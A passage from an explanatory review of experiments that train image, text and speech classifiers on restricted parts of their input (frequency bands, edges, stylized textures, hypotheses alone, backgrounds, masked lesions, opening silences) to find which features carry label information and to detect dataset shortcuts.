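where T is 1 for the waves to keep and 0 for the rest. Setting b to zero deletes the unwanted band. Setting b to random numbers fills it with noise, and setting it to F(x*), where x* is another image drawn at random from the dataset, fills it with real detail from the wrong photograph.

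They used this last method on STL10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained one ResNet-18 on the full images, another on only the frequencies below a cut-off of 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the highest, and a third on only the frequencies above it. Both restricted networks reached high training accuracy, but the high-frequency network did poorly on the validation images. The low-frequency network generalised better and held up better against added noise. The experiment reappears in Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025).

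Replacing a band with the same band from a randomly chosen image controls for several side effects of deleting it. Every image still has energy in every band, so the network can't adapt to an empty one, and the contrast of the kept band doesn't need rescaling. The borrowed band still contains information about the other image's label, but because that image was chosen at random, this doesn't help predict the right label. To do well on new images, the network has to learn to ignore the borrowed band.

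This is a hard test for the high-frequency network because the borrowed low frequencies are much stronger than the fine detail and show the outline of some other object. Poor validation accuracy may mean that fine detail holds little general information about the label, or that the network couldn't find that information behind the wrong object. Deleting the low band and rescaling the rest would remove the other object's outline, so training networks on both versions of the same dataset would help to separate these explanations. Luo and colleagues compared the ways of filling a band and found similar results, but they were measuring which bands matter to networks already trained on complete images, so the choice may still matter when a network is trained on the altered images.

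Luo and colleagues also conclude from the high training accuracy that both bands contain enough information to tell the classes apart. This doesn't follow, because a network can memorise its training images. Wang and colleagues' network fitted shuffled labels, which have nothing to do with the images. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so memorising is even easier. Validation accuracy is better evidence because it is measured on images the network wasn't trained on.

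The thesis connects frequency bands with the Lipschitz constant K of a network, the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. A large K means that a small change to the input can change the output a lot. Luo trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten low-pass cut-offs, and estimated K from the steepest response to any of 500 validation images. The estimate was higher when the training images had more high-frequency content.

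Luo also proves that K ≤ ∫ 2π‖ζ‖ · |f̂(ζ)| dζ, where f̂ is the Fourier transform of the network's function f. This bound concerns response frequency, which describes how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. The experiment instead filters image frequency, which describes how brightness changes across a picture, so it does not confirm the bound. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes the two. They are plausibly linked, because fine detail is faint and a network that depends on it has to react steeply to small differences.

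### Sorting by variance instead of frequency

A researcher can also derive the bands from the dataset. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,072 components. For photographs, the components are ordered roughly by frequency, with broad patterns first.

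Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, kept various sets of components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on each. A 1-Lipschitz network's output never changes by more than its input does, so if it scores the right label more than √2·ε above every other label, no perturbation of length ε can change its answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition, here with ε = 36/255.

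| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3072 contain only 2% of the variance, but they are enough for 85% ordinary accuracy. Even the last 1,024 components, with 0.02% of the variance, are enough for 39%. This does not imply robust accuracy, because a small perturbation can overwhelm such weak signals.

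The combination of components 1–16 and 513–3072 leaves out the middle of the range. Its 86% comes from the ordinary network and its 35% from the robust one, so the 51-point difference isn't a drop in one network's accuracy under attack. Leaving out the middle lowered the ordinary network's score by 8 points and the robust network's by 27, relative to the scores on complete data. Adding the faint components to the first sixteen raised ordinary accuracy by 43 points and robust accuracy by only 4. Apparently, the robust network needed the middle components, while the ordinary one could largely use the faint ones instead.

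Prach and Lampert built an artificial problem with the same structure. Each input has d − 1 large numbers, all +1 or −1, and one tiny number, δ·φ. The value of φ is +1 or −1, taken from a random table with 2^(d−1) entries, one for each combination of the large numbers. The label is the sign of the tiny number. A classifier that uses the tiny number is always right, but a perturbation of size δ can erase that number, so a robust classifier must learn the table instead. They prove that for any number of training examples there is a problem of this kind, with d large enough, on which every learning method averages below 51% robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 is much less extreme, since robust networks reach 62% on the complete data.

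### Do networks use high frequencies?

The experiments above show that image networks can learn from high frequencies, but how much an ordinary network relies on them varies a lot between datasets.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports low-pass tests on networks trained on complete images. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell to 18.6% with a mask of radius 5, while that of a network for ImageNet-sized photographs fell by only about 7% with a mask of radius 37. If those photographs were 224 pixels wide, the masks kept about 8% of the frequencies in the CIFAR-10 images and 9% in the photographs.

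Image size may explain the difference. The masks kept a similar share of the waves, but the CIFAR-10 mask kept detail up to 5 cycles across the picture and the ImageNet mask up to 37. A CIFAR-10 image can't have more than 16 cycles from side to side, so the outline of a cat's ear may count as high frequency there and as low frequency in a large photograph. A result about "high frequencies" in CIFAR-10 may therefore be about detail that would be considered coarse in ImageNet.

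*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found similar differences when frequencies were removed during training. The researchers divided the spectrum into four bands, deleted a random share of one band from the training images, and tested on complete images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

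These figures understate the importance of low frequencies, because a tenth of the lowest band still got through. They seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result that networks trained without low frequencies were close to chance on complete CIFAR-10 images. The remaining tenth may explain the difference, because a network that sees a few low frequencies in training can learn to handle them at test time.

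Maiya and colleagues also measured which frequencies of an adversarial perturbation most affect a network's output. These were the higher frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and the low to middle frequencies for TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks. The pattern was similar in other network designs and at other image sizes, so the researchers attribute it to the dataset alone. This suggests that image size is not the whole explanation, although sensitivity to a perturbation is not the same as reliance on a band. The datasets also differ in their subjects and number of classes. Shrinking the same ImageNet photographs to several sizes and repeating the band-by-band training on each would test the effect of image size directly.

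The training method affects accuracy on filtered images even when the dataset stays the same. On the CIFAR-10 images filtered at radius 5, the standard network scored 18.6%, while a network trained with a penalty that favours sensitivity to low frequencies scored 78.3%. As with the DenseNet on low-pass images, missing information explains only a small part of the standard network's drop in accuracy.

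Average accuracy can also hide differences between classes. A network might recognise one class from a handful of frequencies and need most of the spectrum for another. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn in Image Classification?*, Shunxin Wang and colleagues (2023) study frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a particular class. On artificial data, networks first learned whichever frequencies best distinguished the classes, whether low or high. The early preference for coarse structure in CIFAR-10 may therefore come more from the data than from any fixed tendency of networks. On natural images, the shortcuts involved texture for some classes and shape for others, and neither larger networks nor more varied training images fully prevented them.

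Their follow-up, *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2025), found frequency shortcuts in networks trained on ImageNet as well. Most of these shortcuts matched texture patterns. They helped on unfamiliar test sets that kept the texture of photographs and hurt on renditions such as drawings, where the texture is different.

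## Training on shape, texture or colour alone

Frequency bands are easy to compute, but they don't match the properties people name when they describe a picture, such as shape, texture and colour. Researchers have to define these properties before they can isolate them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. It defines a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so a photograph filled with bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape.

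### What the altered images keep

A researcher can keep shape by reducing each photograph to its edges. The Canny edge detector smooths the image, finds where brightness changes sharply, thins each edge to a line and outputs a black-and-white drawing. The Sobel filter outputs the strength of the brightness change at every pixel, so its images are softer and keep more texture. Canny drawings still keep some texture, such as a zebra's stripes, because the edges of the stripes are also sharp changes in brightness.

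Silhouettes remove the inner edges as well. Geirhos and colleagues made 160 of them, only for testing, from photographs of objects on white backgrounds. They had to check each one by hand, because a program can't distinguish parts that should be filled in with black, such as a car wheel, from holes that should be left open, such as the one in a doughnut. Checking a training set of a million photographs this way would take far too long, and the corrections add a person's knowledge of the object to the images.

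Shuffled tiles keep colour, texture and small parts of the object. Rotating each tile in place removes less shape than shuffling does. Burgert and colleagues measured an edge similarity of 0.339 for rotation, about two-thirds higher than for shuffling.

The simplest way to isolate colour is to replace each image with its average colour, which leaves three numbers. Shuffling the pixels instead keeps every colour in its original amount, but the shuffle must differ from image to image. If every image is shuffled the same way, the result looks like noise to a person but keeps all the original information, and a network can still learn that blue in certain positions used to be sky.

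Style transfer leaves texture in the image but makes it useless for predicting the label. Geirhos and colleagues used a method called AdaIN, in which a trained network converts a photograph and a painting into stacks of feature maps. Each map x from the photograph is then shifted and rescaled to have the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the matching map y from the painting:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y).

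A second network turns the result back into an image. Geirhos and colleagues did this once for every ImageNet photograph, each time with a randomly chosen painting, and called the new dataset Stylized-ImageNet. The new texture is unrelated to the label, as are the frequency bands that Luo and colleagues took from random photographs.

Style transfer replaces an image's colours as well as its texture, and Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the paintings also add too much high-frequency detail. Burgert and colleagues object that textures transferred this way bring colour and pieces of contour with them. Their criticism is of test images whose texture comes from another class of object, where these extra cues point to the wrong label. In Stylized-ImageNet the cues come from random paintings, so they don't point to any label.

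### BagNets and Stylized-ImageNet

The BagNets of Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, are trained on unaltered photographs but can't relate distant parts of them. Brendel and Bethge took a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters, which combine neighbouring positions, with 1-by-1 filters, which don't. Each output of the last layer then depends on a patch of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels square. The network turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 numbers, h(p), and scores each class c with a linear classifier:

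score(c) = average over all patches of w_c · h(p).

The score is an average, so the position of the patches doesn't affect it. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, BagNets had the correct label among their five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images (chance is 0.5%). With 17-pixel patches, this top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, matching AlexNet, an influential network from 2012.

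These BagNet figures show that local features are sufficient for ImageNet. People sometimes take them to show that texture is sufficient, but local features also include small shapes and parts of the surroundings. The most informative patches for flamingos showed beaks, and those for the tench, a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

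Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets and an ordinary ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet and tested them on both kinds of image. Their top-5 accuracies were:

| Network | ImageNet training, ImageNet test | ImageNet training, stylized test | Stylized training, stylized test | Stylized training, ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
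| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The BagNets check for leakage by showing how well small patches still predict the label after stylization. With 9-pixel patches, accuracy fell from 70.0% on ordinary photographs to 10.0% on stylized ones, so the network's design can't explain the low score. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that stylization removes local texture cues. It removes most of them, but 10.0% is still twenty times chance, so some of the original texture, or very short pieces of contour, must still help. The 48.9% accuracy with 33-pixel patches is harder to interpret because a patch that size can hold a whole eye or beak, which stylization is meant to preserve.

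The ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of the image, scored 79.0% on stylized images. Like the networks trained on low-pass CIFAR-10, it did slightly better on the unaltered photographs, scoring 82.6%. Geirhos and colleagues take this as evidence that features learned from stylized images carry over very well to ordinary ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the networks trained on stylized images had already learned from the original textures. According to the appendix, they started with weights trained on ordinary ImageNet, which worked better than starting from random weights. Sixty passes through the stylized images probably overwrote much of that earlier learning, but some of the 82.6% may come from the first round of training. For the same reason, 79.0% is probably higher than a network would reach if trained on stylized images alone.

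With that caution, the two restrictions together show that much of the label information in ImageNet is available in more than one form. A network can do well from small patches without information about how they fit together, and fairly well from the larger arrangement when the local texture is misleading. Neither result shows which form an ordinary network uses. The ordinary ResNet-50's 16.4% on stylized images doesn't show this either, because the images were unlike any in its training set. Geirhos and colleagues drew their conclusion about texture bias from a separate cue-conflict test, whose interpretation Burgert and colleagues dispute.

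Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks resemble BagNets. The class scores of their 33-pixel BagNet had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a network from 2014. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images scrambled into textures. The resemblance is weaker for newer, deeper networks such as DenseNet-169, which combined distant parts of the image more.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on stylized and ordinary images together. After further training on ordinary images alone, its top prediction was correct for 76.7% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, which was trained only on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues also credit shape-based features with making networks more robust to damaged images. On a benchmark of fifteen kinds of corruption, the network trained on both sets had an error score of 69.3, where lower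 is better, and the ordinary network had 76.7. But the network trained only on stylized images scored 77.3. It made fewer errors than the ordinary network on noisy images and more on most kinds of blur, so learning from shape did not by itself improve robustness to every kind of corruption.

### Do shape and texture models make the same mistakes?

Two restricted classifiers with the same accuracy may get the same images right or different ones. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained shape models on Canny or Sobel edge images and used a small BagNet for the texture models. They tuned the training settings separately for each kind of model. For every test image, they recorded whether each model was right (1) or wrong (0), then calculated the correlation between the two models' results.

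The Canny and BagNet restrictions lead networks to succeed on substantially different images. With 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images per class, the correlation between the two models' correct predictions was 0.143, compared with 0.324 for the two kinds of edge model and 0.598 for two ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On STL-10, the Canny model and the BagNet again had the lowest correlation, at 0.212.

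If two models fail on different images, combining their predictions might correct some of the errors. Jain and colleagues tried several simple rules, such as averaging the two models' probabilities, and reported the best result for each pair:

| Pair of models | CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | Full CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 96 by 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 54.0% | 92.8% | 63.4% |
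| Two Sobel models | 54.7% | 87.4% | 54.9% |
| Two BagNets | 43.5% | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary and Sobel | 58.2% | 92.2% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary and BagNet | 53.0% | 93.0% | 62.0% |
| Sobel and BagNet | 55.1% | 92.3% | 59.4% |

When labels are scarce, combining models trained on different features helps. The best CIFAR-10 pair beat two ordinary networks by about 4 points, and on STL-10 a Canny model with a BagNet scored 61.4%, against 57.1% for two ordinary networks. But low correlation between the models' answers isn't enough. The Canny model and the BagNet had the least correlated answers on the small CIFAR-10 set, but together they scored only 50.6%, below a single ordinary network's 52.5%, because both were weak.

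With the full datasets, the shape and texture pair no longer beat two ordinary networks. On ImageNet, combining the shape and texture models added almost 7 points to the accuracy of the better one, compared with 3 points for the ordinary pair. But they started much lower, with the Sobel model scoring 51.9% alone and the BagNet 52.6%, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary network. Given enough labelled data, an ordinary network apparently learns most of what the two restricted models learn between them.

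Jain and colleagues got larger gains from co-training, in which two models each label a pool of unlabelled images and both then train on the labels that either model was most confident about. After twenty rounds, they trained a new ordinary network on the final labels. On CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labelled images, co-training a Sobel model with a BagNet gave 74.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for two ordinary networks. This advantage also depends on having few labels. On STL-10 it shrank from 6 points with 1,000 labelled images to zero with 4,000.

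They also tested what happens when a feature predicts the label only in the training data. They tinted the labelled STL-10 images with a different colour for each class and left the test images untinted. The ordinary network scored 14.0% and the BagNet 13.1%, barely above chance. The Canny model scored 56.0%, almost the same as its 56.3% without the tint. This is also a good leakage check, since it shows that the edge drawings kept almost none of the colour cue that misled the other two models.

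Co-training with the Canny model on untinted, unlabelled images raised the BagNet's accuracy to 55.3%. The method needs unlabelled images in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the label. In a similar experiment on photographs of celebrities, all the women in the labelled data were blond and none of the men were. Co-training led to 92.0% accuracy at predicting gender when hair colour was balanced in the unlabelled photographs, but only 78.5% when it was as skewed as in the labelled ones.

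### Telling datasets apart

In the experiments so far, people have a firm opinion about which features should determine the label. An image of a cat, for example, should be labelled "cat" because of the cat. The method can also be used when nobody knows in advance which features predict the label. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to tell which of three large collections an image came from. The collections were YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion images from a public archive of web pages). The network classifies each image separately, so it can't compare the statistics of several images from one collection.

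Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, used restricted training to find out what gives the collections away. They took a million training images from each and trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small modern image network, on the complete images. It reached 82.0%, where chance is 33.3%. They then trained the same design on each altered version, except for captions, which went to a language model. The last column below gives the share of above-chance accuracy recovered, calculated from their figures:

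| What the training data kept | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Map of object types, pixel by pixel | 69.8% | 75% |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9% | 59% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% | 63% |
| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% | 67% |
| Canny edges | 71.0% | 77% |
| Object outlines from a segmentation model | 73.2% | 82% |
| Estimated depth | 73.1% | 82% |
| Pixels shuffled differently in each image | 52.2% | 39% |
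| Pixels shuffled in one fixed order | 58.5% | 52% |
| Average colour | 48.5% | 31% |
| Low frequencies, in greyscale | 70.4% | 76% |
| High frequencies, in greyscale | 79.2% | 94% |

Shuffling tiles of 16 by 16 pixels left accuracy close to the full 82%, so the network hardly needed information about how the parts of an image fitted together. The shares add up to far more than 100%, so the different versions must contain much of the same information. The shares therefore don't measure how much of the difference between datasets is due to each feature.

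Zeng and colleagues conclude that semantics (what an image depicts) and structure (object shapes and spatial layout) both contribute heavily. The evidence for semantics is good. A classifier given a one-sentence caption of each image, and no pixels, still recovered 63% of the above-chance accuracy. Even a simple classifier given only a list of the objects in each image reached about 52%.

Structure is harder to separate from semantics. Outlines scored higher than captions, but an outline drawing often shows what the object is, and a map of object types also shows the objects' shapes. The outlines and depth maps also came from other trained networks, which may pick up traces of image compression or resolution and pass them on. Replacing those networks with smaller ones changed accuracy by less than a point, so the results probably don't depend on a particular model's size, but this doesn't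 rule out such leakage.

To test for these traces more directly, Zeng and colleagues passed the images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Accuracy fell only to 77.4%. They suggest that low-level traces matter less than semantics, but note that the autoencoder may not remove the traces. Training on high frequencies alone recovered 94% of the above-chance accuracy, so fine detail carries plenty of information about the source, whether that information comes from the objects or from the way the files were made.

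Other network designs mostly gave similar results, with one large exception. On pixels shuffled differently in each image, a ResNet-34 scored 60.8%, more than 8 points above the ConvNeXt-Tiny. The order of those pixels is random, so both networks could use only the mixture of colours, and the ResNet used it better. Testing only the ConvNeXt would have underestimated how well colour predicts the source.

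Zeng and colleagues also compared average colours, detected objects and captions to find out how the collections differed, which can't be learned from accuracy alone. YFCC images were much darker than the rest, and a classifier given only average colours recognised them easily but often confused CC and DataComp. YFCC also had more outdoor scenes, more people and more kinds of object per image. DataComp had more product pictures and digital graphics, often on plain backgrounds, and CC had a mixture of the kinds of image found in the other two.

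Zeng and colleagues trace these differences to how each collection was made. Flickr users upload personal photographs and landscapes, while web pages contain more advertisements and graphics. DataComp's creators also kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which may explain why its pictures tend to show a single object.

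## Training on the part of the input that should not matter

Zeng and colleagues had no firm view of which features should distinguish three image collections. Many other tasks, by definition, require a particular part of the input, such as the photograph when answering a question about it or the mole when diagnosing one. A researcher can remove that part from every example, train a network on the rest, and check whether it still beats chance. If it does, the dataset probably contains a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label without the information the task is supposed to depend on.

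In language research, a classifier trained only on the part of the input that should not matter is called a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the method, which is keep-only training with a restricted test, meaning that the classifier is trained and tested on that part alone. Here, a high score indicates a problem with the data, because that part should not predict the label.

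### Guessing the label from one sentence of two

The task in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs mentioned earlier, is natural language inference. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it can't be true, and "neutral" if it could be either true or false. Since the label describes how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to predict it.

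Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). They used fastText, a simple program that uses only which words and pairs of neighbouring words a text contains. They also tested three networks that received both sentences, and the last column below gives the results for DIIN, the best of the three.

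| Test set | Always guessing the commonest label | Hypothesis only | Both sentences (DIIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% |

A classifier trained on the hypothesis alone recovers 63% of DIIN's above-chance accuracy on SNLI, and a little over 40% on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied writing. These figures compare two very different models. Feng and colleagues later trained BERT on SNLI both ways, and it scored 70.10% with the hypothesis alone and 88.28% with both sentences. By the same measure, the hypothesis-only version recovered about 66% of the full version's above-chance accuracy.

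The clues come from the way people made the datasets. Crowd workers received a premise, such as the caption of a photograph, and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Writing thousands of these quickly encourages habits. To find the habits, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

This is above zero when a word occurs with a label more often than it would if the two were unrelated. They added 100 to every count first, so that a rare word couldn't top the list by luck. The giveaway words were different for each label:

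- Entailment went with general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and with vague amounts such as "some" and "at least". Workers had apparently replaced "dog", "guitar" and "beach" with something broader.
- Neutral went with added details, such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because", which are plausible but don't follow from the premise.
- Contradiction went with "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and also with "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

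The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. Half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some of the workers' habits may have come from their instructions, which included an example that turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a stick" for neutral. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so fastText must have combined many small clues to reach 67%.

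Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into Easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and Hard ones, which it had not. DIIN scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. They conclude that such networks rely heavily on the clues. The gap is evidence of some reliance, but a network that ignored the premise and used the hypothesis as fastText does would score close to zero on the Hard part. Some Easy examples may also be easy to infer from the premise, since "animals" follows from "dogs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with the question of whether full-input models ignore the premise. Answering it requires tests on those models themselves.

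Many other language datasets have the same weakness. Poliak and colleagues audited ten inference datasets in 2018. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). Kaushik and Lipton studied reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) reports that they trained models on only part of the input and still outperformed the best full-input models of the time on several datasets.

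Restricting text in several ways can also help to locate a clue. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extended dataset recognition from images to text. The researchers gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, where chance is 20%. Because the prompts were the same, the classifier probably didn't rely on topic. When the researchers tried to distinguish answers that one model had produced with different sampling methods, accuracy was at most 59.6%, where chance is 50%, so this kind of classifier doesn't reach high accuracy on just any sets of answers.

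Shuffling the words of each answer left accuracy at 88.9%, while shuffling the letters cut it to 39.1%. Word choice alone therefore provides most of the signal. But accuracy stayed above 90% when another language model rephrased or translated the answers, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. Sun and colleagues infer that the models also differ in the content of their answers. This is plausible, though a paraphrase may also preserve an answer's length and the order of its points, so the result doesn't completely isolate meaning.

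### Photographs without the object

The equivalent audit in object recognition is to train a network on backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test photographs in each. They then removed the objects in three ways: covering the object with a black rectangle, filling the same rectangle with repeated strips of the surrounding background, and blacking out the object along its outline. A ResNet-50 trained on the complete photographs scored 85.95% on complete test photographs, where chance is 11.1%.

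| How the object was removed | Restricted training, restricted test | Restricted training, complete test | Complete training, restricted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | 54.30% | 42.10% | 32.94% |
| Rectangle filled with background | 50.25% | 49.06% | 40.54% |
| Blacked out along its outline | 70.91% | 48.94% | 42.22% |

Backgrounds alone are enough to do much better than chance. The version filled with background is the cleanest of the three, and its 50.25% recovers about half of the above-chance accuracy. The 70.91% is not a fair measure of backgrounds, because a black shape with a bird's outline still shows that the object is a bird. On complete photographs, the network trained on outlines does no better than the one trained on filled rectangles, apparently because it had learned to use the black shapes, which ordinary photographs don't contain.

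The filled rectangles can leak information too, because their seams show how large the object was. To check this, Xiao and colleagues took a network trained only on cut-out objects against black and tested it on the background-only images. It scored about 23%, and they attribute the excess over chance to the size of the rectangle. But the network may also have learned something about backgrounds, because an automatic tool made the cut-outs and the researchers removed those with a lot of leftover background only from the test set. Training a network on plain black-and-white rectangles, as Rong and colleagues did with masks, would measure the leak directly.

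Xiao and colleagues avoided filling the hole with an image-generating network because such a network might have learned that a gap in a picture of a flower usually contains an insect. It would then have drawn an insect there, putting information about the label back into the image.

It is debatable whether a background should count as irrelevant. Fish live in water, and people use the surroundings to identify objects that are blurred or half hidden. The background is a harmful shortcut only if its link with the label will fail where people use the classifier. An audit can't show whether the link will fail, because its test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

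### Medical images with the diseased area covered

That argument is harder to make for medical images, because doctors know roughly where the disease should be visible. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in 2,594 close-up photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection. They removed the evidence in stages. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline, which doctors use in diagnosis. Then they covered the lesion with a black rectangle, which hides the outline but shows the size. Finally they enlarged every rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of an image 299 pixels wide.

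A follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), repeats these scores and adds a version in which the average training image replaces everything outside the lesion. The score is AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Guessing gives 50%, regardless of how common each label is.

| Lesion | Original surroundings | Surroundings replaced by the average image |
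|---|---|---|
| Visible | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Blacked out along its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Under a black rectangle | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Under a rectangle of at least 250 by 250 pixels | 71.1% | 59.8% |

With the lesion and most of the picture hidden, the network still reached an AUC of 71.1%. Bissoto and colleagues compare this with the 67% scored by 157 German dermatologists in another study, who saw uncovered lesions. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images. A better control is the network that the researchers trained and tested on completely black images, which scored 50%.

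The right-hand column may help explain the 71.1%. In its bottom row, only the size and position of the rectangle should still differ between images, yet the network scored 59.8%. The researchers had let the rectangle grow beyond 250 pixels to cover larger lesions, so the largest lesions, which are more often melanomas, still had the largest rectangles. AUC scores don't add up, but the rectangle could account for a good part of the 21 points above chance. The rest presumably comes from the skin and whatever else is in the border.

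Nobody has identified the cue in that border. In 2019 Bissoto and colleagues thought the border was unlikely to contain real medical information, because none of the usual diagnostic checklists would apply to it. By 2020 they accepted that the surrounding skin might give legitimate context. They also marked seven possible cues by hand in every image, including hair, rulers, ink and dark corners, and found only modest correlations with the diagnosis. The network may have combined many weak cues, or used camera differences that people can't see.

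The likely cue was easier to guess in early research on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Most studies took all their COVID-19 images from one online repository and their other images from older collections, so a network could get the diagnosis right by recognising an image's source. One study reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 images from the repository and 50 healthy images from a collection of children's X-rays.

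Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the lungs with a black central square up to 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet to identify which of four collections each image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and at least 0.96 for most. By comparison, a well-known network that received complete X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 at telling pneumonia from healthy lungs. With the largest square, however, AlexNet assigned 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images to the right source.

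They then trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from others, still with the lungs covered, and took the non-COVID test images from a collection left out of training. If differences between the collections no longer helped the network, the AUC should have been 0.5. It was 0.68 or 0.62, depending on which of the two mainly adult collections they left out, and between 0.36 and 0.42 when they left out the children's X-rays. Scores below 0.5 also indicate dataset features, because the children's images looked so unlike the other healthy images that the network classified them as COVID-19. Testing on a new source therefore removes much of the shortcut but can introduce another misleading cue.

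### The silence before the speech

In fake-speech detection, the feature that shouldn't matter can be a single number, such as the length of a silence. ASVspoof 2019 is a standard dataset of genuine and computer-generated speech. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that its genuine recordings tended to begin and end with longer silences. Speech synthesisers usually produce none, because developers trim the silences from the recordings used to train them.

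A small network trained to detect fake speech from only the length of the opening silence, in seconds, had an equal error rate of 15.1%. At the threshold where this rate is measured, a detector accepts the same share of fakes as it rejects of genuine speech. Guessing gives 50%. The network's accuracy reached 85%.

The researchers also trimmed the silence from the recordings and retrained three ordinary detectors:

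| Detector | Error with silence | Error after trimming and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| CNN | 7.48% | 26.27% |
| LSTM | 8.33% | 27.28% |

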